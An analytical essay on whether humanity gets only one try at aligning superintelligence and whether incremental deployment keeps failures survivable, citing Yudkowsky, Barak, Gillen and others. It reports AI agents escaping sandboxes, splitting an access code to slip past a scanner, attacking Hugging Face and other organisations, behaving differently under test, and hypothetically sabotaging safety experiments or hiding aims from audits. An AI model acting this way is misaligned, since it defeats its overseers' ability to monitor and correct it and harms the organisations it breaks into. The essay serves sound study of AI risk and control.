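In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. He returned to the point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. There he compares artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, with three projects that allowed no second attempt.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected something to go wrong after launch, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

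Yudkowsky's point is that engineers could repair some of Viking 1's faults by radio, but they couldn't repair a fault in the radio link itself because the lander was on Mars. Facebook's engineers, by contrast, could drive to the data centres when a faulty command cut them off from their own tools in 2021. Viking 1 shows that a correction process can destroy itself. But the lander had already outlasted the roughly 90 days NASA had planned for, so the example doesn't show that this usually happens before the process has been useful.

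NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

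After the loss, NASA flew copies of most of the probe's instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss ended the original mission but left humanity able to try again. A project is therefore one-shot if failure would leave nobody to try again, and he thinks that is true of superintelligence.

His last example is the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. That would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat them, and by then it was too late for France to extend the line.

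Yudkowsky imagines a French official who denies that France has only one chance in the war, since soldiers will clash many times and France won't fall when it loses one clash. He calls this a fallacy of composition, assuming that the whole has a property because its parts do. A company can design several bad running shoes before it makes a good one, but it goes out of business only once. Similarly, developers might retrain a model hundreds of times and still have only one chance to keep control of a system that could overpower them. If he is right, having corrected many AI failures doesn't show that developers could correct a loss of control.

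LessWrong commenters disputed some of the essay's history. One, citing military historians, said that France had built the line to force the Germans into a single decisive battle, mostly in Belgium, and that this worked, but the French army lost. Another pointed out that Germany also had only one shot, and its plan succeeded. So a project can be one-shot without being likely to fail.

We also can't estimate how often first attempts fail from three chosen failures. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, similarly objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author describe accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mention all the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

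A former aerospace engineer in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay gave rough failure rates for beginners, using cubesats as the example. These are very small satellites that universities and small companies often build from ready-made parts. Until about 2009, around half of them either never made contact after launch or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 percent. The engineer attributes most of the drop to experienced companies launching many copies of the same design, and to parts that had already flown on other satellites. Cubesats are a crude comparison for AI, but their record suggests that earlier attempts help a great deal when the next one is similar.

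### Before and after

Yudkowsky thinks the step to superintelligence will be unlike anything developers have practised. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain why in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Developers have to align an AI *before* it is powerful enough to kill them, and it has to stay aligned *after* it is. They can run as many tests as they like before that point, but they can't safely test what happens after it, because nobody would survive a failed test to learn from it.

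Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. You could first let him play at being dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching, and they could beat him up and refuse him the job. Even if Bob behaves well under those conditions, he might behave very differently once he commands an army.

Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it has a real chance to take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is easy enough to fool, so the test leaves out the more capable AIs that people have most reason to worry about. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from having built one yourself. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power, but their prediction would depend on a theory of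 how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory under the conditions in which it had to be right.

A well-supported theory can still fail in new conditions. Newton's laws predict everyday motion very accurately, but they are wrong for anything moving close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. An engineer who relied on Newton's laws to send a package to a distant planet at near light speed would have failed despite centuries of successful predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a solid theory and good tools sometimes get a new system right the first time, but they think AI researchers have neither.

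In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described another difficulty. A rocket flies the same way whether it carries an astronaut or a dummy of the same weight, so a test with the dummy is good evidence of what will happen to the astronaut. An AI may be able to recognise a test, and might then behave well only until the test ends.

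AI systems can already behave differently when they think a situation isn't real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published its malicious software package after deciding that it was in a simulation. The model behaved worse because it mistook reality for a test, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But the incident supports their more basic point that an AI may behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere.

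### One AI or many?

Claim (a) does not specify how many AI systems would be involved. Carlsmith uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the ability of an AI or group of AIs to disempower humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four kinds and thinks some are much easier to avoid than others.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of whether people can avoid it |
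| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from other AIs | Plausible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | A group of AIs that are able to plan together | Harder, but people may be able to prevent or delay it |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs that seek power within a short period, without planning it together | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs that seek power over a long period, without planning it together | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to respond |

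To prevent any single AI from gaining a unilateral advantage, people have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. This would be difficult if one system could improve or copy itself so fast that nothing else could keep up. Even if progress is slower, people may need other AIs to help them. For example, a bank might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and a country might need an AI-run army to defend itself against another one. AIs would then hold more and more of the world's power, and people would be safe only as long as those AIs didn't join forces.

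Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this dependence by making more use of security software that doesn't act on its own, developing technologies that favour the defender, or stopping AIs from communicating without supervision. He thinks this last measure may be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, but would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones. If AI development continues unabated, he considers it likely that some group of AIs will eventually have a coordination advantage.

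The attack on Hugging Face showed how easily this kind of separation can fail, since agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated in it. They were far from able to disempower humanity, and most were probably copies of one model, which may cooperate more readily than AIs from competing companies. Still, OpenAI failed to keep agents apart in a test it designed and ran on its own computers.

Even complete separation would not rule out correlated takeovers, because AIs can react to the same event without talking to each other. A war might give many of them a better chance of seizing power at the same time. Or one AI might rebel openly, and others might join in because they expected it to win. If one AI escapes from its developer in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first escape, but they might not cope with both in the same week.

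People might not notice when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith points out that there may be no clear moment when this happens, because each system may have only a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI trying to take it, as Kulveit and colleagues described.

### Learning anything and learning enough

Christiano made the best-known objection to Yudkowsky's argument in a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected developers to learn a lot from ordinary trial and error.

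Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that developers could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems but could not learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. He had not literally said that people would learn nothing. One reader who returned to *AGI Ruin* in 2026 found its other comments on the value of this information extremely negative, and judged Christiano's charge a mild exaggeration.

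The May 2026 essay revived the dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected old objections from Christiano, Carlsmith and others, and said that they misrepresented the essay's core point. Another participant explained the complaint with an analogy in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. Bob replies that she is underrating how much selling paintings helps pay the rent, but Alice already knows that it helps and wants to know whether the total will be enough.

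Other participants thought that the objectors had understood this, and that the disagreement had always been about how much developers can learn, which the essay gave no way to estimate.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose comment was on Habryka's list, restated his view in more detail. He thinks that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can substantially change this probability. How much it changes depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. This process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AIs that can manage it. Marks said that Yudkowsky's essay hadn't changed his mind because it didn't address how useful this preparation would be.

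Suppose there are five critical tries, each with a 20 percent risk of a permanent catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 67 percent. If preparation reduces the risk in each try to 2 percent, the total falls to about 10 percent. People could therefore agree on the number of critical tries and still disagree about whether the situation is close to hopeless.

The numbers in this debate are guesses. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a LessWrong post on the risks of superintelligence, one participant thought having three years to work on near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. Kokotajlo guesses that humanity would have roughly a two in three chance of succeeding at a single critical try if the only other problem were people's usual optimism about their own projects. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help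 build the next, and he thinks competition between companies makes everything worse. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if companies follow their current plans, and somewhat lower overall because governments might agree on better rules. He says he has no good method for calculating these figures.

### Is it the last try rather than the first?

Some critics object to the word "first". Developers have already built general-purpose AI systems that were too weak to threaten humanity, and they will probably build many more, learning something about alignment from each one. If a later system overpowers people, it will be the last one they build, so "last try" would make more sense. Earlier AI systems would also have helped to design it, which makes it less clear that the attempt was humanity's own.

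This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the first general AI will decide humanity's future. But a failure on the last try would be just as permanent, and earlier tries help only if they were similar enough to the last one. For example, some of what French generals learned from fighting Germany in the First World War misled them in 1940.

Kokotajlo treats being "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back, an eleventh flight with a new crew is hardly a first try. A rocket's first flight into orbit is much more of a first try if every earlier rocket stayed inside the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects the critical step in AI to be more like the flight into orbit, partly because developers tend to change many things at once between models. Critics who expect a smoother path would place it closer to the eleventh capsule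 flight, so renaming the try doesn't resolve the disagreement over claim (c).

### Can developers fail many times and recover?

A more substantial reply is that developers can get alignment wrong many times and repair it each time, just as engineers build better bridges after one falls down. People who hold this view expect that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage, because large models are expensive to build and AI has so far improved smoothly. They also expect each well-behaved model to help developers supervise the next one, which will be only slightly more capable.

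Barak makes a similar argument against a sharp division between before and after. AI systems overtake people in different skills at different times, and people also use AI to improve their defences. He therefore expects a series of increasingly serious failures long before one that could kill everyone. He admits that people might explain these failures away and still end up in a very bad place, but says they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

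Yudkowsky answered that gradual change doesn't remove the problem. At some point, people have to go from failures they can study to a failure that would kill anyone who might study it, and what they learned from the earlier failures has to apply to that one. Someone in the discussion of his essay made the same point about the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size would do so, testing one a tenth as large and then one twice that size helps only if the smaller tests produce some measurable sign of the danger.

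Barak expects that if models are developing a tendency to deceive people in pursuit of their own goals, developers will notice it growing from one generation to the next. The tendency would stay hidden only if models concealed their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

A participant in the discussion of Barak's post described how Barak could be wrong. Suppose AI capability could be rated on a scale, and schemers learn to hide reliably at level 5 but can take over only at level 20. Researchers could catch and study schemers only below level 5, but the lessons would have to hold up to level 20. The schemers they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

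A misaligned model might also do permanent damage before any AI could take over. If developers used it to help build its successor, it could falsify the results of a few safety experiments so that the successor shared its goals instead of the developers'. It could then leave the takeover to a later, more capable model. Developers could still fix this for a while, but only if they discovered it and knew how. Barak doubts that a model would identify closely enough with future models to wait for one of them to succeed. Nobody can be sure of this, but if he is right, misaligned models will often act too early and reveal themselves.

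### The AI may have only one try too

An AI attempting to take over the world would also be doing something complicated for the first time, and it couldn't fully rehearse how billions of people would react. If one-shot projects usually fail, perhaps the AI's first attempt would too.

One reply on LessWrong was that a large enough difference in ability makes the number of attempts unimportant. An adult who plays a single game of chess against a baby has only one chance to win, but isn't worried. The person who had raised the objection answered that human society is much less predictable than a chessboard, and that the first AI to attempt a takeover probably wouldn't be capable enough to foresee everything people might do. This seems right if the attempt comes early, but it is less reassuring if the AI waits until it is far more capable.

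Humanity also has to survive every attempt, because AIs need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent. People can lower these odds by learning from failed attempts. If they halve the chance of success after each one, the total chance never exceeds 19 percent, however many attempts follow.

People could learn from failed attempts only if they noticed them and took them seriously. The person who raised the objection worried that early attempts might be so clumsy that companies would treat them as ordinary security problems, while later AIs would learn from them how to do better. A failed takeover could also do enormous harm. For example, an AI might release a deadly virus and then fail to seize control.

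### How strong is each claim?

Claim (a) is a forecast, and it is more plausible for a group of AIs than for a single one. No known system can disempower humanity today. If companies keep making AI more capable and governments and businesses keep giving it more control, a large enough group of AIs could eventually do so if they all turned against people. This isn't inevitable, because people can decide how much power to give AIs and how much to rely on AI to supervise other AI.

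Claim (b) is true almost by definition if AIs disempower everyone completely, since people with no power would have no means of recovering it. But any extinction would be permanent, so permanence alone doesn't make AI a special case. If a spacecraft sent to deflect an asteroid misses, the space agency can try again as long as there is time to send another. A hostile superintelligence, once launched, could itself prevent any further attempt. Failures that fall short of this, including most failed takeovers, would leave people able to respond.

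Claim (d) doesn't follow from (a) and (b), and nobody has shown that failure is probable. The book's reviewer in Lawfare points out that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. But (d) is only the claim that failure is not very unlikely, and with everyone's lives at stake, even a 1 percent chance would be far too high. AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations in the past year, so nobody has grounds to be as confident in AI as Carlsmith is in his bottle of water.

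Claim (c) is the hardest to judge, because all the evidence about it must come from weaker systems. Barak complains that this seems to make Yudkowsky and Soares's position immune to evidence, since they could dismiss any good result as coming from a weaker system. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also criticises the book for its lack of evidence. When Barak asked what results from current AI would change people's expectations, one participant gave two answers. The first was for developers to get models to almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities, such as not deleting a user's code and not lying in their written reasoning. The second was for researchers to completely explain how GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, works. The participant thought either result would be significant, though probably not enough to change their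 overall view.

A record of successful predictions would be more direct evidence against (c). Researchers could study one model, write down how a much more capable one will behave with more freedom, and then check. If they were right for several successive generations, including some large jumps in capability, it would be harder to argue that lessons from weaker systems don't carry over. It would also help if researchers could reliably find hidden goals that a separate team had deliberately trained into a model. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems, because they might expose a dangerous plan while people can still stop it.

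Other findings would make (c) more likely. A safety method might work on several generations of models and then suddenly fail on the next. Investigators might discover that a model had hidden its aims in every test its developer ran, or that models behave well mainly when they can tell someone is testing them.

The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's expectation that failures will appear early, while people can still study them, but early warnings did not always lead to an adequate fix. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents got back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests.

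## Can deployment in small steps keep each failure survivable?

Releasing AI in small steps can keep many failures survivable, particularly when the harm depends on how many people use a product. It helps less with failures during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because they happen before release. It also requires someone able and willing to stop between steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, but they decided for themselves when to stop and restart.

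### The case for small steps

*Incremental deployment* means releasing AI systems in steps, each adding some capability or access, and learning from each step before taking the next. For example, a company might give a new model to 50 employees, then to 1,000 customers, and later to everyone. It might also release slightly better models every few months instead of working privately for years before releasing a far better one.

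OpenAI calls deployment in small steps "iterative deployment". According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles from early 2025, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were more dangerous than they seemed, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

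Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on a similar assumption, that capabilities won't jump far when developers add a little more computing power or research effort. If that holds, researchers can try their safety methods on each new model and see which methods are starting to fail.

Barak argues from the same premise. A critic had compared the arrival of dangerous AI to the day when a football team stops training and plays a real match. Barak answered that there will be no single match day, because companies already use AI models for real work and give them more freedom over time. In his view, developers only have to apply lessons from each model to the next, not directly from today's chatbots to a system that could take over the world.

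Suppose each model has a capability score, and a certain fault first appears at a score of 10 but can't cause a disaster below 1,000. If a developer goes straight from 1 to 1,000, the first model to show the fault can already cause a disaster. If the developer doubles the score each time instead, six models, scoring from 16 to 512, will show the fault before one can cause a disaster.

This works only if several things are true:

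1. The harm a failure can do grows with the size of the step, so a small step can do only a little.
2. People can see the failures.
3. What people learn at one step still applies at the next.
4. People correct each failure before they take the next step.
5. Somebody can stop, and will.

Gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee that each failure will be survivable. Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this inference. Collier replied in the discussion that she had meant only that people might be fine, and that the book should have addressed that possibility.

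### A failure that OpenAI caught early

OpenAI's clearest success with this approach involved a model built to work on its own for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company began with limited, monitored use by its own staff. Earlier models generally stopped when they met a restriction in their *sandbox*, the closed environment in which a model runs, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

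In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions told participants to submit their work on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access code. The model split the access code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete code never passed through the scanner.

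OpenAI suspended access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Because each action might look harmless by itself, it also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the model. OpenAI then replayed a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

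This is OpenAI's account of its own work, and the trial lasted only a few weeks. But it is a good example of what advocates of small steps hope for. The old tests had missed the problem, limited use revealed it, and OpenAI could withdraw the model from its staff without much disruption.

Even here, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries in the same competition cited it. This did no harm because the post only described a better way to train a small language model, but instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers could have spread the same way.

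OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The limits on internal use did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack began in a security test.

### How much harm can one step do?

Limiting access works best when harm is proportional to use. Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one in 10,000 users. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of endangering anyone, while a release to 100 million would endanger about 10,000 people. But the trial has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. The company would need about 30,000 users for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and about three of them would get the bad advice. Smaller trials therefore do less harm but are more likely to miss faults.

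Limiting access helps much less when one user can do most of the damage. If a model could help someone create a pandemic virus, cutting the number of users from 100 million to 1,000 would make it far less likely that one of them would try, but it would not make the virus any less deadly if somebody did.

Small gains in capability can also produce large increases in harm. If an attack on a power grid requires 20 actions in a row, an agent that succeeds at each action 90 percent of the time will complete the whole attack in only 12 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per action, that rises to 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, to 82 percent. Testers who measured single actions would see modest progress while the chance of a blackout rose almost sevenfold.

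One of Barak's critics said that failures may become more likely gradually without growing gradually in size. A slightly better model may be only slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the catastrophe would be no smaller. In the power grid example, Barak is partly right to expect lesser failures first. The weakest agent fails in 88 percent of its attempts, and each failed attempt gives the grid's operators a chance to notice the attack.

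### Failures that nobody sees

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to this kind of optimism in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He agrees that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If this works for AI, he argues, humanity will probably survive anyway. He concludes that if AI kills everyone, it will mostly be in cases where this process fails, so researchers who want to prevent this should concentrate on those cases.

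Deployment in small steps could fail because capabilities rise too fast or because an AI deliberately hides its aims. Wentworth also worries that ordinary training, if it rewards a model for answers that look good to people, may teach it to conceal problems even when it has no plan to deceive anyone. People also may not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works perfectly and he shares the plans online, but he never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and repeatedly testing the generator's power output would not reveal that.

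Wentworth's argument helps researchers choose what to work on, but it doesn't show that iteration is likely to fail. Nearly all deaths from lightning happen during thunderstorms, but we can't infer from this how common thunderstorms are. People can also change which problems are visible. If researchers learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings, they can find and fix failures that they could not have corrected through trial and error.

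Events in 2026 show that developers miss many problems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. In a separate review that began after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations by late October about unauthorised activity by its agents.

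Even when a developer knows about a failure, other people may not. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May. Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If developers keep failures to themselves, each company has to learn from its own accidents, and the industry learns much less from small steps than it could.

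### When testing runs out of visible problems

Testers may see some failures but will miss the dangerous ones if those appear only under conditions they can't create. Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that iteration will quickly fix the problems developers can detect and then stall.

Gillen is replying to a hope about *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that doesn't resist correction. An AI that is nearly corrigible might help its developers find and remove its remaining flaws. If so, they would only need to get close enough to corrigibility for repeated improvement to fix what remains.

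He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You can find and fix leaks until the ship passes every test, but it also has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. You have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake, estimate the strongest waves, and make each part strong enough for them. Careful engineers can do this because they understand the materials and can test the strength of each part separately.

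Gillen thinks AI developers lack this understanding. Their equivalent of the storm is an AI that has helped with many large research projects, improved itself, and thought hard about what it wants. When developers see bad behaviour before then, the easiest response is to train the model against examples of it. The behaviour disappears from the tests, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to pass. Smaller steps wouldn't help much with this. Gillen considers slow progress with poor feedback as bad as fast progress.

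Commercial pressure could make this worse. A participant in the discussion of Barak's essay expects companies to ignore a fault until it annoys customers. The participant predicts that companies won't be able to afford to withdraw the model while researchers look for the cause, so they will settle for a patch that makes the fault rarer and harder to notice, and then build a more capable model.

Gillen accepts that better tests improve the odds somewhat, but he concludes that this route is almost certain to fail after imagining many flaws that could pass every test and appear later. He admits that imagining hidden flaws may lead someone to overestimate how likely they are. Shipbuilders can check such estimates against the record of earlier ships, but no such record exists for AIs that went on to improve themselves.

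Some readers thought the ship analogy left out an important possibility, that the AI might notice a conflict in its own aims while it still wanted to help, and report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most changes in an AI's aims to be too quick or messy to catch. One reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with long periods of doubt, and Gillen thought this was a decent analogy. If an AI's aims changed gradually in this way, a developer who moved slowly would have a much better chance of catching the change than one who built a new generation every few months.

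OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and its long-running model is evidence for both sides. Tests designed for less persistent models missed the new behaviour, so those lessons did not fully carry over. But OpenAI also found that when the model did better on tests based on its real failures, it behaved more safely in use. Barak's argument requires only that lessons carry over a small gap like this at each step, and nobody has yet tested a gap as large as Gillen's.

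### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to use trial and error before a model can do serious harm. When children go bowling, bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball on course. In the same way, developers who can't be sure of aligning a model correctly would put several safeguards around it that catch mistakes. The process has seven steps:

1. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large amount of data but hasn't yet learned to behave as an assistant.
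2. They train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Several times during this training, they audit the model by many methods at once. For example, some researchers examine its internal workings while others try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause.
5. They return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
6. They repeat this until the audits find nothing wrong. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why.
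7. They begin to release the model inside and outside the company, and keep monitoring it. A serious new warning sign takes them back to step 4.

Anthropic reports an early example from its tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and Anthropic reduced the problem by adjusting the later training.

The proposal relies on several different tests because none is good enough alone. If six tests each miss 40 percent of misaligned models, and their errors are independent, only about 0.4 percent of misaligned models will pass all six. But independence is hard to achieve. If 5 percent of misaligned models can recognise any test and behave well in it, at least 5 percent will pass however many tests developers add. Anthropic argues that a model about as capable as a human expert would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good tests at once.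 It would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones.

Anthropic admits that reusing the same tests weakens them. Each time developers reject a model and try again, they select a little more strongly for models that pass the tests, including misaligned ones the tests miss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with passing the tests as the proxy and an aligned model as the goal.

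Suppose the audits catch 95 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that developers learn nothing from their failures. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model will pass after about two attempts on average, and it will have a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, it will take about 17 attempts, and the model that passes will have an 83 percent chance of being misaligned. Although the audits are equally accurate in both cases, developers who have needed many attempts should trust a clean result much less.

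Real developers would learn something from each failure, so their later attempts should be more likely to succeed. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the tests might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but an unlucky developer with only two or three tests could fail after a handful of attempts.

It also recommends asking a separate team that knows all the tests to build a misaligned model that can evade them. If the team succeeds, the tests need improving. If it fails, that is only limited evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible that the team didn't try.

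Anthropic designed this method for early AGI. Its two main assumptions are that developers can detect misalignment and that they can fix it with existing methods. Anthropic expects both to become less reliable once AI is much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. The first systems to do this research would have to be trustworthy, and people would rely mainly on the audits to tell whether they were.

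### Correction against capability growth

Barak's argument also requires people to correct one failure before they build a much more capable system. A common measure of capability is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months.

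OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. At this rate of doubling, time horizons grow about 1.6-fold in 84 days. If the best AI could complete a four-hour task on the day of the intrusion, the best AI 84 days later could complete a task of almost six and a half hours.

| Delay | Length | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every two months |
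| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI noticed | 8 days | 1.05-fold | 1.1-fold |
| From the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI noticed | 54 days | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| From the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI told the government | 84 days | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| From the exposure of J.C. Penney's links until Google's Penguin update | 14 months | 11-fold | 128-fold |

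Growth of 1.6-fold is small enough that lessons from the Medicare intrusion probably still applied when people could begin to act on them. A delay as long as Google's would be much more serious for AI. Google could take 14 months to develop a general remedy for paid links because spammers in 2012 were using much the same methods as in 2011. An AI company that took 14 months to fix a fault would be applying the fix to models with 11 times the time horizon of those that failed.

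These figures are only a rough guide. A model that can work for 1.6 times as long isn't necessarily 1.6 times as dangerous. The 84 days also measure how long it took for the government to find out, and OpenAI could have fixed the fault before then. But a victim can't strengthen its defences against an intrusion it doesn't know about. If OpenAI had released a new model every two months, a more capable one would have been in use before the government learned what the previous one had done.

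Progress may also speed up. Google DeepMind assumes that progress is smooth relative to computing power and research effort, not relative to calendar time. If AI does much of the research, a great deal of effort could fit into a few weeks, and progress that is smooth by DeepMind's measure could still be too fast for people to respond to. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that a METR study from November found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

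In late November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model (one of its most capable) to help develop later ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and says the company may lengthen its own. The 2026 incidents suggest that a longer wait would make a real difference. OpenAI took less than 14 days to notice the Hugging Face attack but 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, so a 14-day wait would have covered only the first, while a 60-day wait would have covered both.

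AI can also speed up correction. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own sandboxes, and the agents found flaws its staff had not known about. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But some steps still happen at human speed, such as government officials opening an email or a parliament passing a law.

### Steps before the first release

A release schedule can't control what happens before release. Even an extremely cautious schedule would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

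Developers could respond by starting the small steps earlier. They could require a model to earn internet access, passwords and use by their own staff, as they already do with access for customers. After a configuration error in September gave a research model limited internet access, OpenAI blocked internet access for its frontier training. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

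UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train a new model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. At present, a company can use a highly capable model internally for months while outsiders debate the safety of an older one.

Training is harder to divide into steps than release. A company may spend months on a pretraining run and end up with a model far more capable than its last one, without anyone having used a version in between. Developers can save and test partly trained versions, but testing doesn't give them the experience of ordinary use, which revealed the problems with OpenAI's long-running model.

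### Who can stop?

If a step goes badly, somebody has to be willing to delay the next one. Many people doubted that a leading AI company would do this while its competitors continued, and they gained some evidence in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

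Both companies nevertheless stopped some work within the year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the internet access incident. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour by the model.

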